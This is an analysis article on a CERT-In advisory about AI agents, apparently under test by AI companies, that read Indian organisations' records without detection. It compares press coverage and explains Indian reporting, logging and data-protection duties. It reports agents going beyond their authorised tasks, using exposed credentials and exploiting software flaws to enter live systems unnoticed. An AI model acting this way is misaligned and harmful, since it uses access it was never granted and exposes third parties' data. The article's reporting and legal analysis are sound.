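| Business Standard | The need for tighter controls | Summary under the headline, as "most" companies | Seventh paragraph |
| eSecurity Planet, a trade website | Access to corporate data without detection | Headline | Not in the headline or summary |

*AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026), published by eSecurity Planet on 20 October, is the only one of the five stories with the failure to detect in its headline. This may be because many of the site's readers probably work in security and would want to know why nobody noticed.

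PTI gave the failure nearly as much prominence, but in a way that could mislead. Its summary states that none of the affected organisations detected the access, and the first sentence of the story covers both the agents under test and the criminals. Somebody who read only these two parts could easily conclude that CERT-In had plainly said that none of the criminals' victims detected the access. CERT-In's general statement that the affected organisations "could not detect" the access may include those victims, but the word "none" comes from its account of the disclosed cases. Further down, PTI separates the two groups and uses "none" only for the disclosed cases.

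None of the five led with the criminals alone, and only Hindustan Times gave them equal prominence in its headline. The reason is obvious, since criminals attack companies every day and AI companies' tests had never been known to enter Indian systems before. But the criminal campaign may be more urgent news for a business owner, because it is the only part of the advisory in which CERT-In describes attackers who wanted money and came back within days.

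Hindustan Times also reported in its summary that both kinds of attacker had used old, well-known security gaps. This explains more about why the agents got in than the word "rogue" does, but the fact that nobody noticed the intrusions is in neither the headline nor the summary.

### How did "none" become "most"?

Business Standard reported that CERT-In had said "most of the companies" the AI models and agents targeted did not know about the breach. CERT-In said that none of the affected organisations in the disclosed cases had detected the access.

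The newspaper's "most" is weaker than "none", because it suggests that some companies noticed. But "targeted" covers a larger group than "affected", because it includes companies that the agents tried and failed to get into. CERT-In published no figures for that larger group.

CERT-In's claim can be true when Business Standard's is false. In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 targeted organisations noticed in time. CERT-In's "none" was still true of the ten reported cases, but Business Standard's sentence would have been false, because only 40 of the 100 had no idea.

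The reporter may have changed "none" to "most" to cover the criminals' victims as well. Some of those victims had tried to clean up their systems, so they evidently knew that something was wrong. But that wouldn't justify "most", because CERT-In gave no number of victims for either group, so nobody outside the agency can work out whether a majority were unaware.

*Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026) repeated the claim eight days later. It was a rerun of the Business Standard story on the news site Rediff, with a new list of key points, one of which reads "Most affected organisations were reportedly unaware that their networks had been breached." The list replaced "targeted" with "affected", which turned a loose paraphrase into a plain contradiction of CERT-In, at least for the disclosed cases.

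CERT-In has not reported any company that noticed the intrusions. If a minority did, it would be useful to know what they did differently.

### Did "rogue" agents "break into" the systems?

Reuters wrote that the AI models "broke into" live systems. CERT-In described the disclosed cases more mildly, writing that the models "had reached" the systems and that the recorded activity involved "reading business records". But CERT-In also used hostile language, calling the AI agent "the attacker" and putting "Attack Vectors" in the advisory's title.

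"Broke into" is a fair description of entering without permission. Most people would accept that a stranger who lets himself into a house with a key he found under the doormat has broken in, even though the door is undamaged. But the phrase is misleading about the method. Someone who pictures a forced door will wonder how the owners missed it, and may conclude that the alarms failed or that the agents were brilliant hackers. It is much easier to see why there was no alarm if they picture a stranger with a key.

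Kanchwala avoided the problem in the Free Press Journal by writing that agents had accessed systems "without permission" and mentioning the exposed credentials in the summary below. The analysis Deshmukh rendered compares the weaknesses to leaving the front door unlocked or writing a password on a sticky note. "Broke into" fits the Hugging Face and Medicare cases better, because the agents in those cases exploited software flaws.

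The Indian-language headlines varied too. Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, used "sendh", a word that originally meant the hole a burglar cuts in a wall. Taken literally, it suggests even more force than "broke into", although Hindi newspapers routinely use it for data breaches.

The Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) used "chorthi" in its headline, meaning that the agents leaked or siphoned off the organisations' secrets. This changes CERT-In's claim more than a burglary metaphor does, because it describes what happened to the data after the agents got in. CERT-In reported that agents had read the records, but did not report that they had passed them on to anyone. Madhyamam's summary is more careful and mentions only unauthorised access to systems and confidential information.

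Mathrubhumi (2026), also in Malayalam, has a headline closer to CERT-In's account. It says that AI agents have intruded into Indian organisations "too", presumably referring to the foreign cases.

"Rogue" is harder to assess than "broke into" because it concerns why the agents acted as they did. The word suggests an agent that has turned against the people it works for. CERT-In claims only that the models' actions went beyond what their tasks authorised, which an agent could do while trying very hard to finish the job.

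Two days before the advisory, *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026) made much the same point in The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper. Seth argued that the danger may be an AI system that pursues its objective in a way its creators did not anticipate, rather than one that becomes "evil". His example was the Medicare agent, which was assigned to find public information about spending on medicines. The "rogue" in the headline usually means something stronger than this, and Hindustan Times' "strayed" would suit it better.

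If the Indian cases were similar, calling the agents "rogue" blames them too much. AI companies gave them tasks and internet access, and did not notice until later which systems they had entered. The affected organisations had left credentials exposed or granted overly broad permissions, which a criminal could also have exploited.

Seth also mentions suspected agent activity against public Canadian government websites in September. Canada's Cyber Security Centre said it had no indication of a compromise, and its layered defences were designed to detect and block malicious activity regardless of the source. This is only weak evidence that the defences work against agents, because probing a public website is very different from entering a database with a valid key. But the principle is sound, because a company that spots an unfamiliar address using its key can cancel the key without knowing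 whether the intruder was a person, a rogue agent or an agent following instructions.

### Did the government or the companies reply?

CERT-In's advisory is the main official response, and it is partly for AI companies. According to Deshmukh, CERT-In told model developers to block outgoing network connections by default in their research and evaluation environments. An agent in such an environment can reach only addresses that the testers have approved.

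This would probably have prevented the disclosed cases, unless the testers had approved the affected systems' addresses. It could be hard to use for tests that need the open web, such as researching wholesale prices, because nobody can list every useful website in advance. Testers also have to check that the block works, since Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake.

By early December, no Indian minister appears to have made a statement on the cases or answered questions about them in Parliament. No AI company appears to have confirmed that its agents were involved. According to the analysis in Deshmukh's post, none of the leading AI developers' official statements mentioned access to Indian systems. OpenAI's account of the Medicare case, published after the Hugging Face breach forced the company to review its records, referred only to Australian systems.

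Australia responded much more publicly. ABC News reported that the prime minister criticised OpenAI, and Information Age reported that a minister released emails and text messages about the breach to parliament. OpenAI has apologised for the intrusion, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

The main reason for the difference is probably that everyone knew whose agent had entered the Australian portal. CERT-In named nobody, so no particular company in India has had to answer questions. A provider that was not involved could deny it, but this would increase suspicion of the others, and a provider that was involved has little to gain by saying so. The companies' silence is therefore poor evidence of whether any of them was involved.

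The affected organisations may be silent because they don't know they were affected. Those that do know might worry about losing customers. They could still help anonymously, for example by letting CERT-In publish how many of them found the intrusions in their logs once they knew where to look.

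## What does Indian law require of an organisation that did not notice?

An organisation that learns of an intrusion from an outsider must report it to CERT-In within six hours of hearing about it, however long ago the intrusion happened. India's data protection rules will also require organisations to monitor who reads personal data, but only from May 2027, so this requirement did not apply to the intrusions in the October advisory. It is less clear whether a foreign AI company must report what its agent did.

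### The six-hour limit

The limit comes from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The Directions took effect in June 2022 and bind government bodies, data centres, service providers, intermediaries (such as web hosts) and every "body corporate". According to CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), that term includes sole traders as well as companies, so the Directions would apply to the invented distributor even if one person owned and ran it.

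The Directions list 20 kinds of incident that organisations must report, including unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches and data leaks. The FAQs define a data breach as the taking of information from a system without the owner's knowledge or permission, and a data leak as the release of confidential data into an untrusted environment, perhaps because of a bad configuration. An incident in which an agent reads invoices with a leaked key fits at least one of these three kinds, so the distributor wouldn't have to decide whether reading a record counts as exfiltration before reporting the incident.

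The FAQs limit the six-hour deadline to some of the listed incidents, such as severe attacks on public infrastructure, incidents that endanger people, and data breaches and leaks. The deadline therefore still applies when an agent has read an organisation's customer records. CERT-In also warns that the FAQs are "not a legal document", so they are a weak excuse for a late report.

The six-hour reporting deadline runs from "noticing such incidents or being brought to notice about such incidents". The second half of this phrase covers organisations that learn of an incident from someone else. CERT-In's FAQs apply the same deadline, from the same starting point, to incidents that go undetected for a long time. A report about an intrusion from last spring is therefore on time if the organisation files it within six hours of noticing the intrusion or being told about it.

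The wording doesn't settle when a message counts as notice. Suppose an AI company's email reaches a shared inbox on Saturday and an employee opens it on Monday. The organisation could argue that the incident was brought to its notice on Monday, and CERT-In could argue that this happened on Saturday. In the Australian case, staff saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived. A six-hour deadline counted from its arrival would have passed about 30 hours before they saw it.

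An organisation probably can't wait for proof either, because the FAQs define an incident as a "real or suspected" adverse event. It can send CERT-In whatever it knows within the six hours and add the rest later.

### The 180-day log requirement

The Directions also require organisations to "enable logs of all their ICT systems" and keep them for a rolling period of 180 days. Organisations must give the logs to CERT-In when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders them to.

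It is debatable whether the requirement to log "all" systems covers reads of data, which many cloud systems do not log by default. Databases are systems, and the FAQs mention database logs and ask organisations to record both successful and unsuccessful events. An agent's read with a valid key is a successful event. But CERT-In also writes that the choice of logs depends on the organisation's sector, and a log of successful logins would also record successful events. A distributor that had logged every connection to its database, but not which records each connection read, would have a reasonable defence.

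The Directions do not require anybody to read the logs. A company could store 180 days of perfect records, never open them, and comply.

In June 2022, CERT-In gave small firms until 25 September 2022 to comply (CERT-In, 2022). No later amendment appears to have changed the reporting or logging duties. CERT-In's website still linked to the 2022 Directions in late November 2026, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) gives the six-hour limit as current law.

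On 4 November, CERT-In published guidelines on AI security audits that repeat the 180-day requirement and apply the six-hour limit to all AI-related security incidents, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). But the guidelines give no legal basis, start date or penalty, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The 2022 Directions are therefore a more reliable source for the duties of an organisation that did not detect an agent.

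### The data protection duties that start in 2027

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament enacted in August 2023, puts most of its duties on the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The distributor is the data fiduciary for its customers' records, even if a cloud provider stores them.

The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, from the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), require reasonable security safeguards and list the minimum. Organisations must control access to personal data and have "visibility on the accessing of such personal data" through appropriate logs, monitoring and review, so that they can detect unauthorised access. They must keep these logs for one year.

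This requirement addresses what went wrong in the disclosed cases much more directly than the 2022 Directions do. "Visibility" implies a log of reads, and "review" means somebody has to look at that log.

The Rules also require an organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach to tell each affected person without delay what happened and when, what the consequences may be and how to protect themselves. It must also describe the breach without delay to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. Within 72 hours it must send the Board a fuller account that covers the causes, the remedies and any findings about who was responsible.

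None of these duties applies yet. They start 18 months after the official gazette published the Rules, but lawyers differ by a day on the start date. Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives 13 May 2027, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Regulatory Alert Enforcement of DPDP Act and Notification of DPDP Rules* (2025) gives 14 May. The notification is dated 13 November 2025, but PIB dates it to 14 November.

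Only the definitions, the provisions that set up the Board and the rule on consent managers (services through which people manage their consent) are in force so far. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) reports that the rule on consent managers took effect on schedule on 13 November 2026, which suggests that the timetable hasn't moved. Under the start dates in the Rules, the 72-hour notice to the Board doesn't yet apply, although Chambers describes it as if it did. The Board also had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

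| Duty | Time limit or period | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident to CERT-In | Six hours from noticing or being told | Since June 2022 |
| Keep logs of all systems | 180 days | Since June 2022 |
| Monitor and review access to personal data | Continuous | From May 2027 |
| Keep the logs needed to detect unauthorised access | One year | From May 2027 |
| Tell the people affected | Without delay after becoming aware | From May 2027 |
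| Tell the Data Protection Board | Without delay, with details within 72 hours | From May 2027 |

### An invented case: a call on Monday morning

Suppose an AI company phones the distributor at 9 a.m. on Monday 16 November 2026. The company says one of its agents used a leaked database key to read customer records on 16 April, seven months earlier.

The distributor has until 3 p.m. to report to CERT-In. Its first report can be short, with the date of the access, the key and the name of the AI company. It must report even if the AI company has already done so, because CERT-In writes that an organisation can't transfer the obligation. The data protection rules don't require the distributor to tell its customers or the Board.

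If the distributor were a payment company, it might have a second six-hour deadline. The Reserve Bank of India requires non-bank payment system operators to report cyber incidents to it within six hours, according to Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026).

The distributor keeps its logs for exactly 180 days, so the oldest entry is from 20 May, 34 days after the agent's visit. If the AI company had called by 13 October, the visit would still have been in the log. The oldest day of entries is deleted every night, so the distributor should stop the deletion as soon as it has cancelled the key.

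Even without the entry for 16 April, the distributor can find out quite a lot:

- **Later visits.** If the log includes reads, it shows every use of the key since 20 May. There may be some, since agents in the disclosed cases reused a credential.
- **How long the key was public.** The dates in the repository's history show when somebody uploaded it.
- **What the key could open.** The database's permissions show which tables an intruder could have read, provided that nobody has changed them since April.
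- **Whether anyone altered the records.** The distributor can compare today's records with a backup from before 16 April, if it has one. This would reveal changes but not reads.

To learn about the agent's visit, the distributor has to ask the AI company for the transcript, the address the agent used, a list of the records it read and an account of what happened to any copies. The distributor can't check the answers against its own log. Neither company can find out whether anybody else used the key before 20 May, which may be the most worrying gap if the key had been public for two years.

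If the visit took place in October 2026 and the call came on Monday 17 May 2027, a few days after the data protection duties start, the distributor would again have until 3 p.m. to report to CERT-In. It would also have to tell the Board and the affected customers without delay, and send the Board the details by 9 a.m. on Thursday. To know which customers to tell, it would need the AI company's list of records. Without that list, it might have to write to everyone whose record the key could open.

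The duty to give notice depends on when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, and the Rules make no exception for breaches that happened before the duties began. The distributor has a better argument that it didn't break the duty to monitor, because that duty did not yet apply in October 2026.

By the summer of 2028, an organisation that follows the Rules will have a year of logs, enough to cover an intrusion seven months earlier.

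### Is failing to detect an intrusion itself a breach of duty?

The 2022 Directions require an organisation to report an incident only once it notices the incident or somebody tells it, and they contain no separate duty to detect one. In its FAQs, CERT-In writes that organisations "need to deploy appropriate security controls" and follow reasonable practices to detect incidents, but the FAQs have no legal force. This gives organisations a poor incentive, because one that never reads its logs has no reporting deadline until someone outside tells it about an incident.

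An organisation that fails to keep logs breaches the Directions even if nobody breaks in. When CERT-In published the FAQs in May 2022, the maximum penalty for not complying with the Directions was a year in prison, a fine of one lakh (100,000) rupees, or both. CERT-In said it would use this power reasonably, and when the non-compliance was deliberate. An administrator who relied on default logs in good faith therefore seems unlikely to be penalised.

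Until May 2027, section 43A of the Information Technology Act also requires a company to pay compensation if its negligent security causes somebody wrongful loss. It covers only sensitive personal data, such as financial or medical records. If an agent had read a customer's record but nobody had misused it, the customer would struggle to claim compensation because he would have to show a loss.

The 2025 Rules will make it easier to hold an organisation responsible, though they don't require it to catch every intruder. They require "reasonable" safeguards and "appropriate" monitoring. A company that logs every read, sends alerts for unfamiliar addresses and checks them daily has probably met its duty, even if it misses an agent that read 50 records from an address it had good reason to trust. A company that misses the agent and keeps no record of who reads its customer data is clearly in breach,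 because it would find it very hard to argue that it had "visibility".

Many organisations will fall between these two, for example by logging reads but never checking the logs. The word "review" in the Rules counts against them, but the Rules don't specify how often logs must be reviewed. The Board will have to decide such cases once its members are appointed, and it may draw on CERT-In's non-binding guidance.

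None of the organisations in the disclosed cases can have broken the monitoring rule, because the agents read their records before the rule applied. Some may have broken the 180-day log requirement, but CERT-In hasn't reported what logs they kept.

### Did the AI companies have to report?

CERT-In called the providers' reports "voluntary disclosures", but its own Directions can be read as making them compulsory. The Directions require any body corporate to report the listed incidents that it notices, and do not limit this to incidents on that body's own systems. In the FAQs, CERT-In writes that "any entity which notices" an incident must report it. Asked whether the Directions cover foreign firms, it answers that they apply to "any entity whatsoever". The law firm Linklaters writes that all regulated entities must report, "including those outside India", and expects several of them to report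 the same incident. If this reading is right, a provider had six hours to report the intrusion after its reviewers recognised that an agent had entered an Indian company's database.

Read literally, these words would require an unconnected business in France to report an Indian data breach that its owner had read about in the newspaper. The duty must have some limit, and the sources suggest two.

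The Directions may apply only to organisations that do business in India. Internet Society (2022) interprets them as covering entities that offer services there. The FAQs partly support this, because they require companies that serve users in India without a physical presence there to name a contact person. On this reading, a provider that sells its chatbot to Indian customers would have to report, but one with no Indian customers would not, even if its agent had done the same thing.

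Alternatively, the duty could apply only to organisations that an incident has affected. The law firm Argus Partners discusses rule 12 of CERT-In's 2013 rules, which puts the reporting duty on those "affected". The list of incidents in the 2022 Directions refers back to this rule. A provider could argue that the access affected the distributor, whose records the agent read, rather than the provider itself. That would make "voluntary" accurate, but it would also mean that the provider could legally keep quiet, even though its agent was responsible for the access and no other company knew about it.

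CERT-In's choice of word is weak evidence for this last reading. The agency may have meant only that it hadn't asked for the reports. If it wants more companies to come forward, it also has a good reason not to accuse the first ones of missing a deadline.

The 2022 Directions seem better read as requiring a provider with Indian customers to report, because they make no exception for whoever caused the incident. The provider could easily miss the deadline. After identifying the incidents in its July cases, Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations involved, none of which is known to be Indian. The duty would also be hard to enforce against a company with no office in India.

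Even if a company's first report was voluntary, the Directions let CERT-In order the company to provide more information about the incident by a set date. CERT-In could use this power to ask for an agent's transcript, but it has not reported doing so.

None of these readings requires the provider to tell the victim, because reports under the Directions go to CERT-In. From May 2027, the distributor will have to notify its customers and the Board of a breach, but the 2025 Rules do not require an outsider to notify the distributor. If the provider kept copies of the customers' records, it might become a data fiduciary for those copies, but it would then have to notify the customers and the Board if somebody breached them.

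The distributor therefore has to rely on the provider's goodwill or on CERT-In. According to the FAQs, CERT-In "coordinates with relevant entities" after receiving a report and helps those affected. The Directions require every organisation to register a contact person with CERT-In, but they set no deadline for CERT-In to call that person. If it did call, the distributor would, on a literal reading, have six hours to report the incident back to CERT-In.
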